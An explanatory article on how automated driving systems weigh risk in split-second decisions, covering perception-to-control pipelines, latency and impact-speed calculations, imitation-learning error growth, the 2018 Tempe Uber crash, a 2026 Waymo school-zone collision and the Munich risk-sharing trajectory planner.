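# Machines that must make ethically weighted decisions in seconds

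## What a machine does between seeing a hazard and acting

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a person steering or braking. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4 on the scale set by the standards body SAE International, which means that within a defined area the system does all the driving, handles its own failures and needs nobody on board to take over. If a child runs into the road in front of such a car, software picks the response, and that response also divides the danger among the child, the people in the car and anyone in the next lane. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how the software should choose. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what information the machine has and how little time it has to act.

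Cars are the main example because engineers have published so much about them, but other machines also act without waiting for approval. An implanted defibrillator shocks the heart when its software classifies the rhythm as deadly. Some fighter aircraft carry a system that takes the controls and pulls up if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Some naval guns fire at incoming missiles once a crew has switched them to automatic. In each case a person set the conditions earlier and has no chance to review the individual act.

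### One hazard, stage by stage

Most driving systems in production split the work into stages, and each stage passes a simplified picture of the world to the next. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura et al., 2026) describes such a chain in a driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a car with this computer.

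The car first senses its surroundings with several cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The cameras deliver a frame every 33 milliseconds (ms) and the lidar a scan every 50 ms. The sensors output raw data, consisting of pixels, points in space and the time of each measurement. The time matters because the car travels several metres between capturing a frame and responding to it.

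Recognition turns the raw data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and size, along with the lane markings and a map of occupied space. People can already fare unequally at this step, even though it doesn't look like a moral decision. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that small objects are harder to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, distinguishes this unequal treatment from deliberate preference. If the system recognises a child two frames later than it would an adult, the car starts braking later for her, even though no engineer decided that she counts for less.

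Tracking links an object in one frame to the same object in the next, which lets the car estimate the object's speed and direction. A single frame cannot show whether a pedestrian is walking or standing still. Designers have to decide how much agreement between frames to require before the car brakes hard. If they require more, the car makes fewer emergency stops for shadows and plastic bags, and so endangers the traffic behind it less often, but it responds later to real people.

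The machine then predicts a spread of possible positions for each tracked object over the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network for this stage. The network outputs a most likely path with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The software uses that distribution to calculate the chance of a collision for anything the car might do next.

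The machine chooses its action during planning. A trajectory is a planned path together with the speed at each point along it. In the Sony Honda computer, it consists of 50 points, one for every tenth of a second over the next five seconds. In Geisslinger and colleagues' design, the planner generates many trajectories and scores each with a formula called the cost function. It picks the trajectory with the lowest score, then repeats the process a moment later. In ordinary driving, the cost function adds up risk, discomfort and lost travel time. When no acceptable trajectory remains, it counts only risk.

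Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. Physics governs most of what happens here.

Some systems combine these stages in an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to produce a trajectory directly from sensor data. The Sony Honda computer runs one alongside the staged chain, and a final module compares the two results. The car normally follows the learned trajectory, but switches to the staged one if the learned one departs from the route or breaks the traffic rules. The two can differ considerably. Saito and colleagues show a moment on a real drive when the staged planner's trajectory went straight on while the learned model's slowed down and turned right. The priorities in a trained network are implicit, whereas a cost function expresses them as numbers that an outsider can read and dispute.

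### Putting a number on danger

The word "risk" has a narrow meaning in this field. It is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do:

R = p × H

Harm, H, is an estimate of how severe the injuries would be, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible). Geisslinger and colleagues derive it mainly from the sudden change of speed that each party undergoes. For a party A that collides with a party B, the change is

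Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts Δv into a chance of serious injury. There is one curve for people inside vehicles and another for vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them.

The fraction at the front of the formula assigns most of the change in speed to the lighter party. When a 1,500 kg car hits a nearly stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed suddenly changes by about 95% of the impact speed, and the car's by about 5%. The people in the car are therefore in almost no danger from this collision, and a planner that considered only their safety would have little reason to brake. Somebody has to decide how much the pedestrian's risk counts against theirs, and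 the number or ranking they choose is an ethical weight. A formula that adds up everyone's risk also contains an ethical weight, because it counts all risks equally.

### A pedestrian, a cyclist and fifteen metres

In the following example, a machine has little time to act. A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second, or m/s) and can brake at 8 m/s². A pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, and a cyclist is riding in the next lane.

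This is a conflict: a situation that ends in a collision unless someone brakes or steers urgently. How it ends depends heavily on latency, the time from a sensor reading to the resulting movement of the brakes or steering. During that time the car carries on at full speed. If the latency is t, the distance left for braking is d = 15 − 13.9t, and the speed at impact follows from

v_impact² = v² − 2ad

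where v is the initial speed and a the braking rate. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time. With a latency of 0.3 s, the car covers 4.2 m before the brakes act and has 10.8 m left. The formula gives 193 − 173 = 20, whose square root is about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h.

| Latency | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 12.2 m | none, the car just stops |
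| 0.3 s | 4.2 m | 10.8 m | 16 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 8.1 m | 29 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 11.1 m | 3.9 m | 41 km/h |
| 1.2 s | more than 15 m | none | 50 km/h |

Equal increases in delay do not raise the impact speed equally. Increasing the delay from 0.2 to 0.3 s turns a near miss into a collision at 16 km/h, because a car that brakes steadily loses most of its speed in the last few metres. Beyond about 1.1 s, braking makes no difference. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately.

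The car could also swerve into the cyclist's lane, and here the definition of risk starts to matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking in a straight line makes a collision with the pedestrian certain, at a harm of 0.4, while swerving brings a 25% chance of hitting the cyclist, at a harm of 0.8. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, the risks are 0.4 and 0.2, so a planner that minimises total risk swerves. But the cyclist was in no danger until the car turned towards her, and the 25% is a prediction from a few frames. Whether either fact should change the decision depends on how the risks are weighted, which this calculation does not settle.

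### How fast machines and people respond

*Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines end-to-end latency as the total delay from sensor input to actuator output, including the time data takes to move between programs. Published measurements rarely cover this entire delay.

Saito and colleagues report an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to finished trajectory, with little variation and a design limit of 350 ms. This excludes the time the brakes and steering take to respond. They tested only stationary and defined scenarios, and expect more variation in busy traffic, where the computer has more objects to process. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) measured longer delays in the open-source driving software Autoware on a full-size vehicle. It took an average of 522 ms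 to get from sensor data to a decision, including 281 ms for perception and 119 ms for planning. About 370 ms of the total was spent passing data between programs. In the slowest 1% of cases, the delay was above 1.04 s. In the example, the car would hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h with the average delay and at 49 km/h with a delay of 1.04 s, before counting any delay from the brakes.

Only a rough figure is available for that last part. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) puts the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels at about 270 ms in a remotely driven car. The researchers could not measure this delay directly, so they subtracted the other delays from the total. Brakes may well respond faster or slower than steering. Adding the 270 ms to the Sony Honda average anyway gives a little under 0.6 s and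 an impact at about 32 km/h.

Delay worsens ordinary driving as well as emergency responses. *SWIFT* (2026) presents a research model with a fast path that takes about 110 ms and a full update of its picture of the world that takes about 940 ms. Its developers tested the effect of artificial delays in a simulator where the car's actions changed what it met next. With a delay of 100 ms, the model had a driving score of 76 and succeeded on 52% of routes. The score fell to 50 at 500 ms and to 11 at 1,000 ms, where the model succeeded on fewer than 1% of routes. Longer delays also made decisions less frequent, down to one per second in the worst case, so the drop in performance comes from both later and fewer decisions.

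Human drivers are slower than most of these figures. *Event-Based Safety Indicator Analysis* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time between perceiving a hazard and starting to brake or steer at 1.25 to 1.5 s in normal driving. Road designers commonly assume 2.5 s, to leave a margin for slow drivers and surprises. Accident reconstruction experts use shorter times, 0.8 to 1.3 s for braking and 0.6 to 1.2 s for steering, according to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*. These times run until the vehicle begins to respond, so the braking times include moving the foot to the pedal.

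A driver's response time depends on how predictable the hazard is, how fast it develops and whether the driver is paying attention, so no single number describes all drivers. Jeong and colleagues note that response time varies more when a pedestrian appears suddenly than when a driver is following another car. On the reconstruction figures, a driver in the example would hit the pedestrian at anything from 41 km/h to full speed. A machine that responds in 0.6 s would still hit her, but at a clearly lower speed.

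### The choice made before the emergency

If the car in the example were travelling at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h, it would need only 4.3 m to stop, so it could wait almost 1.3 s before braking and still not touch the pedestrian. A slow machine could react in that time, and so could many human drivers. Lowering the speed this much helps more than any plausible reduction in the car's latency at 50 km/h.

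Researchers at Waymo and elsewhere distinguish between preventing conflicts and responding to them once they arise. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) calls the first skill conflict avoidance and the second collision avoidance. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) concerns collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start.

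Conflict avoidance also involves moral choices, which are less dramatic but far more frequent. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that every speed limit already balances danger against the flow of traffic. Their planner makes this balance explicit by setting a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind and its passengers arrive later. Similarly, a car between a lorry and a cyclist can shift its lane position away from the lorry, which makes its passengers safer and the cyclist less safe. Hölzer warns that a system making such choices could reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from people in cars to people outside them.

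This distinction was central to a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the road in front of it, past a large SUV. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) and hit her. She reported minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

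Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. It adds, in a passage quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That figure comes from Waymo's own model and concerns only collision avoidance, since it assumes a human driver in "this same situation", including the car's speed.

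The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how the car drove before the child stepped out, which the comparison takes for granted. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the investigation will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The car was travelling at 17 mph, well below the posted limit. Whether that was slow enough is a judgement about how much delay to accept for the sake of a child who might appear, and the system had made that judgement before she stepped out.

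## Why choosing an action is harder than recognising an object

Better object recognition would not have settled whether the car in Santa Monica was going slowly enough before the child appeared. Engineers have made recognition very good by collecting pictures, paying people to label them, and training a network until its labels match theirs. This method is hard to apply to driving decisions for several reasons.

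### There is no answer key

Ten people who look at a photograph of a pedestrian will give it the same label, so a developer can mark a network right or wrong on every picture. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, ten careful drivers might split between braking in a straight line and swerving. None could prove the others wrong afterwards, because the emergency happens only once. If the car brakes and hits the pedestrian, nobody learns whether swerving would have hit the cyclist.

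Developers often fill the gap by treating a human driver's recorded trajectory as the correct answer and measuring how many metres the machine's proposed trajectory departs from it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that such scores often penalise valid alternatives. For example, a machine that waits behind a parked van scores worse if the recorded driver went round it. Training on the same measure can be dangerous. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the trajectory with the smallest average squared distance from all of them runs into the obstacle.

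### A missed pedestrian and a needless stop

A picture classifier normally picks the most probable label. That is sensible if all mistakes cost the same, and on the road they don't. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, M the cost of failing to brake for a real person, and F the cost of a hard stop for nothing. Not braking has an expected cost of p × M, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Braking is the better choice when

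(1 − p) × F < p × M, which gives p > F / (F + M)

If missing a person and stopping needlessly are equally bad, the car should brake when the probability that the object ahead is a person exceeds 50%. If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 1%. The car should then brake even when its software correctly puts the chances at 95% for a plastic bag and 5% for a person.

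Suppose a car brakes for any object with at least a 1% chance of being a person. Among objects at exactly 1%, 99 stops are needless for every one that is for a person, and each hard stop risks a rear-end collision. The harm from a needless stop, F, is larger with a lorry close behind than on an empty road, so the same image of the object ahead can call for different actions. The ratio of M, the harm from failing to stop for a person, to F is an ethical weight because it weighs danger to people in the road against danger to people in vehicles.

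M, the harm of failing to brake for a pedestrian, also changes from moment to moment, since it should count only the harm that braking can still prevent. Early on, braking saves the pedestrian entirely. If the car waits until braking would prevent only a fifth of the harm, M drops from 99 times F, the harm of braking unnecessarily, to about 20 times F. The probability of a pedestrian needed to justify braking then rises from 1% to nearly 5%. With each new frame, the machine becomes more certain whether a pedestrian is there, but braking can prevent less harm.

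Standard recognition scores leave these costs out. The usual score, mean average precision, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right, regardless of how much each object matters to safety. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares it with a score that takes safety into account. The two scores mostly followed a similar trend, but they sometimes differed. In a rural scene with only two objects, three detectors scored much higher on safety than on mean average precision because the object they kept missing was far away and irrelevant to safety. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, one detector scored much lower on safety than on mean average precision.

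### Other people respond

A car's actions can change what the people around it do, whereas labelling a photograph does not change the photograph. If the car edges towards a gap in traffic, the driver behind may brake, which opens the gap, or accelerate, which closes it. The pedestrian in the example may hear the brakes and jump backwards into the space where the car was going to swerve. The planner therefore needs a separate prediction of how people will probably respond to each trajectory it considers.

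A recording shows only one of these futures. When a developer tests a new planner on a recorded drive, the other vehicles usually repeat what they did that day, even if the new planner would have cut in front of them. *iPad* (2025), which describes a driving network, compares 20 snapshots of the network from different points in training. Snapshots with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in an interactive simulator, and the developers suspect that the unresponsive traffic was the cause.

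Simulators only partly solve this. In nuPlan, a widely used simulator built on real driving logs, simulated vehicles can respond to the car, but pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the car does (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025, *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*). Its interactive tests are therefore least realistic for pedestrians, who are most at risk.

### Small errors lead to unfamiliar places

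Mislabelling one picture doesn't make the next one harder for a classifier to label, but a car that drifts 30 cm towards the kerb must make its next decision from a position that careful drivers seldom occupy. Recordings of careful drivers therefore contain little about how to recover. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how badly such errors can compound for a program that learns by copying an expert, as many trained driving networks do.

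Suppose the program makes T decisions in a row and, in situations the expert would meet, errs with a small probability ε each time. The first error comes at any given step with a probability of about ε. In the worst case the program never finds its way back, and all the remaining decisions go wrong too. Adding up over all the steps gives about ε × T²/2 mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result as

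J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total cost over T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. For some tasks the cost really does grow with the square of T. At ten decisions a second for one minute, T is 600. With one error in 10,000, a classifier looking at 600 unrelated pictures would make 0.06 mistakes on average, while the imitator could make about 18. Doubling the time doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

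Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the program drives, the expert says what he would have done in each situation it got into, and the program trains again on the old and new data together. The extra cost then falls to about u × T × ε, where ε is now measured on situations the program itself meets. The factor u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if no recovery is possible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise proves that, in the worst case, questioning the expert does no better than plain copying.

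Later work traces part of this growth in error to how programs were trained to copy. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a program more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. With this loss, plain copying produces error that grows in proportion to T, the number of successive decisions, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the program uses one rule throughout, and that rule can match the expert exactly. If the expert's choices vary at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. Human drivers vary, so the improvement may not fully carry over to driving.

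For continuous quantities such as steering angle, the worst case is worse. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a program that uses only the current state can grow exponentially, as 2 to the power T. A common defence is to predict several actions at once and carry them out before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that even short runs of actions keep the error bounded if the controlled system is naturally stable. In an emergency, however, a car that commits to 0.3 s of driving at a time may respond to a pedestrian 0.3 s later, which in the example turns a stop just short of her into a collision at 29 km/h.

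An emergency lasts a second or two, perhaps 20 decisions, so growth with T matters less there than over the minutes of ordinary driving beforehand. The more immediate danger is that the emergency is unfamiliar. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) showed this with a planner that receives the exact position of every object in a simulator. They placed the car at different distances from roadworks. At a moderate distance, the planner produced a correct lane change. When the car was too close, the planner did not steer sharply enough and planned a path into the obstacle. The program it had learned from always changed lanes in the same way, so the training data contained almost no sharper manoeuvres.

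### An action cannot be taken back

Software that labels an object a bag in one frame can relabel it a pedestrian in the next, with only the delay between frames. A car that has started to swerve must lose its sideways speed before it can return to its lane, and a driver behind may already have reacted. In the DAgger result, u is a limit on how much worse one wrong action can make the outcome if an expert takes over afterwards. Here u is large, because even an expert cannot undo a collision.

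Waiting is also irreversible. In the earlier example, if a designer makes the vehicle wait for three more camera frames before braking, that delay of about 0.1 s can eliminate the only option in which nobody gets hurt.

### Better scores do not always mean better driving

If driving required only recognition and prediction, improving them should make cars drive better. Researchers can check this by comparing open-loop tests, which score a machine's output against a recording, with closed-loop tests, in which the machine's actions change what it encounters next. In a closed-loop test, errors can accumulate and the machine has to recover from them.

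*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several prediction networks to two planners and tested them in 50 difficult simulated scenes. A network with 86% fewer parameters than its full-size version ranked fifth for accuracy but produced the best driving of any learned predictor. With the better planner, it crashed in one scene (2%), against four (8%) for the full-size version, so the ranking could be partly luck. The choice of planner made a larger difference when both planners were given perfect knowledge of everyone's future movements. The simpler planner, which prepares only for the most likely future, still crashed in 12% of scenes, while the better one, which keeps a contingency plan for each of several futures, crashed in 2%.

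Distelzweig and colleagues also gave planners perfect predictions, but overall scores did not improve significantly. On 80 unusually demanding scenes, some planners got worse, possibly because they had learned to work with their own imperfect forecasts. Removing predictions altogether did lower scores, so planners benefited from having them. Scores improved far more when the researchers gave a simple rule-based planner a wider range of trajectories to choose from, including lane changes.

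*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison for recognition. It swaps the types of input given to two driving systems, PLUTO and VAD. PLUTO normally receives exact object positions from the simulator, whereas VAD works from camera images. The paper then separately revises VAD's planning while leaving its cameras and overall design unchanged. These modest revisions include giving planning more weight in training and ignoring detections with less than 50% confidence.

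| Change | Source | Closed-loop score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions for a planner called DTPP, demanding scenes | Distelzweig and colleagues | 37.3 | 25.1 |
| More varied trajectories for a rule-based planner, demanding scenes | Distelzweig and colleagues | 41.9 | 63.7 |
| Camera-based recognition in PLUTO in place of exact data | *Bench2Drive-Plan* | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| Exact data in VAD in place of camera-based recognition | *Bench2Drive-Plan* | 44.3 | 48.8 |
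| Revised planning in VAD, same cameras | *Bench2Drive-Plan* | 44.3 | 56.4 |

All the scores run from 0 to 100, but the two studies used different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

Open-loop scores for whole driving systems have a similar weakness. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven systems and found no reliable relation between closeness to the human driver's path and closed-loop performance. It also cites an earlier finding that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best systems on one popular open-loop test. A network of this type did worse on the harder test in *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied situations. It came last in both open-loop and closed-loop driving, although different systems won the two.

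Newer open-loop scores, which are based on whether a vehicle collides, leaves the road and makes progress along its route, predict closed-loop results much better. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Progress predicted the closed-loop score better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45), partly because nearly all the systems scored above 98% on avoiding collisions.

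Closed-loop scores also reflect ethical judgments about driving. Under one common protocol, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.70. Two penalties for slowness multiply it by 0.49, which lowers the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. A developer who tunes a car to this benchmark adopts the ethical weights built into it.

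### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The most thoroughly documented example of these problems is the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Just before 10 pm, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h) under software control, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

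The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 107 m away. Braking at less than 2 m/s², a quarter of the rate in the earlier example, would have stopped the car in that distance. The software then repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
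| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | along the left lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The wrong labels caused harm because of how the software was designed to track objects. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. The sensors had followed the woman moving steadily sideways for more than four seconds, but none of the labels the software gave her led it to predict that she would keep crossing.

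At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer round the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 s she was too far across for that, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The car did not brake hard because Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", in which the software checked the hazard and looked for another path while the operator had a chance to take over. The software did not warn the operator that the pause had begun.

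Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The company had some reason to worry about traffic behind. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from the rear, although the NTSB does not say how many of those rear-end collisions followed needless braking.

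The pause ended 0.2 s before impact. A second rule then let the car use all the permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. In the threshold calculation above, this rule amounts to setting M to zero whenever braking would only make a collision less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

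Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from her when the pause began. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have reached her at about 18 mph (28 km/h), and she might have been out of its way by then. Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, to keep the ride smooth. Under that limit, the car would still have reached her at more than 30 mph, so the limit mattered at least as much as the pause.

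The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph before impact in the other three.

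The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber then changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the pause. The software also braked hard to soften a collision it could not avoid. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where braking decisions are easier.

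### The case that recognition is still the bottleneck

The Tempe crash also supports putting the emphasis on recognition rather than on the choice of action. The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, and a planner cannot weigh the risk to a person who has been classified as a stationary object. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the car recognised her 4.5 s before impact and started braking more than 4 s before it, so the difficult choices of the last 1.2 s did not arise. Many emergency decisions that look hard may result from recognising something too late.

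Longer tests support this. On simulated routes averaging 12.4 km, Gerstenecker and colleagues scored 28.6 with a planner that received exact object data, while a leading system that relied on sensors scored 4.9. On short routes of about 150 m, the scores were much closer, at 92 and 87. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) finds the same pattern and suggests that errors in perception and control accumulate over long drives. A benchmark made of short routes, such as the one behind the PLUTO and VAD comparison, may therefore understate the value of good recognition. Objects are probably also easier to recognise in simulation than on real streets.

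The planners in Gerstenecker and colleagues' comparison differed in more than their inputs, however, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to recognition. A rule-based program with exact data scored 61.6 on the same long routes, more than twice the learned planner's score. The learned planner's mistakes were not caused by failing to detect objects. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it swerved as if they were still in front of it, and when they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the road, it drove straight at the sign.

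The experiments by Bouzidi and colleagues may explain why both sides can cite evidence. The crudest predictor, which ignored the road layout and other traffic, scored as well as the best learned one when paired with their simpler planner, but came last with the contingency planner. Better information helps only when the planner can use it, so recognition and prediction are likely to matter more as planners improve.

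## The view that the machine should weigh harm and share risk fairly

However well a car recognises the people around it, its planner needs a rule for comparing trajectories that endanger different people. One view is that the planner should estimate the risk each trajectory poses to each person, combine the estimates into one number for each trajectory, and pick the trajectory with the lowest number. People who hold this view disagree about how to combine the estimates, especially about whether it matters who bears the risk or only how much risk there is.

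### Minimising expected harm

The simplest version adds up everyone's risk and minimises the total:

J(u) = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + pₙHₙ

Here u is a trajectory, and each product of p and H is one person's risk.

In the pedestrian and cyclist example, now with new invented numbers, braking in a straight line gives the car a 0.9 probability of hitting the pedestrian, but slowly, at a harm of 0.1. If the car swerves, it misses her but has a 0.15 probability of hitting the cyclist, at a harm of 0.4. Swerving also puts the car's passenger at a risk of 0.01. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for braking and 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.07 for swerving, so the car swerves.

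The best defence of this rule is that everyone involved would have had reason to accept it beforehand. Suppose someone knows she will be in this scene, with an equal chance of being the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger. Her expected harm is a third of the total, or 0.030 if the car brakes and 0.023 if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning in the 1950s to argue for maximising average welfare. The rule also suits a large fleet, since no other rule leads to less harm overall if the estimates are right.

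Real people do not have equal chances of being the passenger, though. A child who walks to school along a robotaxi route but never rides in a robotaxi bears some of the danger and gets little of the benefit. She could reasonably ask why she should accept a rule on the grounds that she might have been the passenger.

Minimising total expected harm also ignores how the risk is divided, so the rule can put all of it on one person. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives an example with two people. In the first option, one person has a 50% chance of the worst possible harm, scored as 1, and the other is safe, for a total of 0.5. In the second, each person has a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6, for a total of 0.6. The rule picks the first option, although many people would prefer the second. The rule can even disadvantage people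 who protect themselves. If a car is bound to hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, the rule picks the helmeted rider because the expected harm is lower.

In the running example, the cyclist would complain that she now carries most of a danger that arose between two other parties. One reply is that the car has no default course to swerve from. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger and his co-authors contrast a car with the runaway trolley in the trolley problem. The trolley is already heading down one track, whereas a car's planner computes every trajectory, including the one straight ahead. This answers the charge that the machine interfered with the natural course of events, but it does not answer the cyclist's complaint.

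### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich kept total risk in their cost function and added terms for fairness. They were following a European Commission expert group's recommendation to manage risk by several shared ethical principles. Their planner repeats four steps ten times a second.

It first generates candidate trajectories, starting from a reference path that follows the lanes to the destination and leaves out other traffic. It then varies the car's final speed and final sideways distance from this path, and draws a smooth curve from the car's present state to each combination. All the candidates cover the next 2 seconds. According to Geisslinger, longer horizons took more computing time without a significant improvement, while a 1-second horizon was too short to assess the danger of overtaking.

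For each candidate, the planner calculates the probability that the car will hit each of the other road users. It takes the bell-shaped prediction of where that road user might be and adds up the part that the car's own outline would cover:

p ≈ ∫∫ f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the probability density, and the integral runs over the rectangle the car occupies. Because the other road user also takes up space, the planner adds two partial distributions, one for the road user's front and one for its rear.

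An S-shaped curve then turns Δv, the sudden change of speed in a collision, into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The result is the probability of an injury of grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 3 is serious and 6 is the maximum. The terms c₀ and c₁ are constants, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

This formula includes some moral choices. It leaves out age and sex. It also counts a death and a grade 3 injury as the same outcome, and the designers say they deliberately avoided ranking death against lifelong disability. In the crash records behind the curve, a blow to the driver's side looked worse than one to the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. A planner using the raw curve would have favored hitting cars on the passenger's side, so the designers made the curve symmetrical.

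Probability and harm change along a trajectory, but the planner needs one figure per person. It takes the highest value that p × H reaches in the 2 seconds, since adding up successive moments would count the same collision many times. The people in the car may face collisions with several road users, and for them the planner can combine the risks as

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

so that separate risks of 0.1 and 0.2 make a combined risk of 0.28. It uses this combined figure to check whether a trajectory is acceptable.

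In the second step, the planner sorts the candidate trajectories into four validity levels. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car physically cannot follow, the second contains those that run into something, the third contains those that exceed the maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains the valid ones. The planner chooses only from the highest level that contains any trajectories, so it still produces an action when none are valid.

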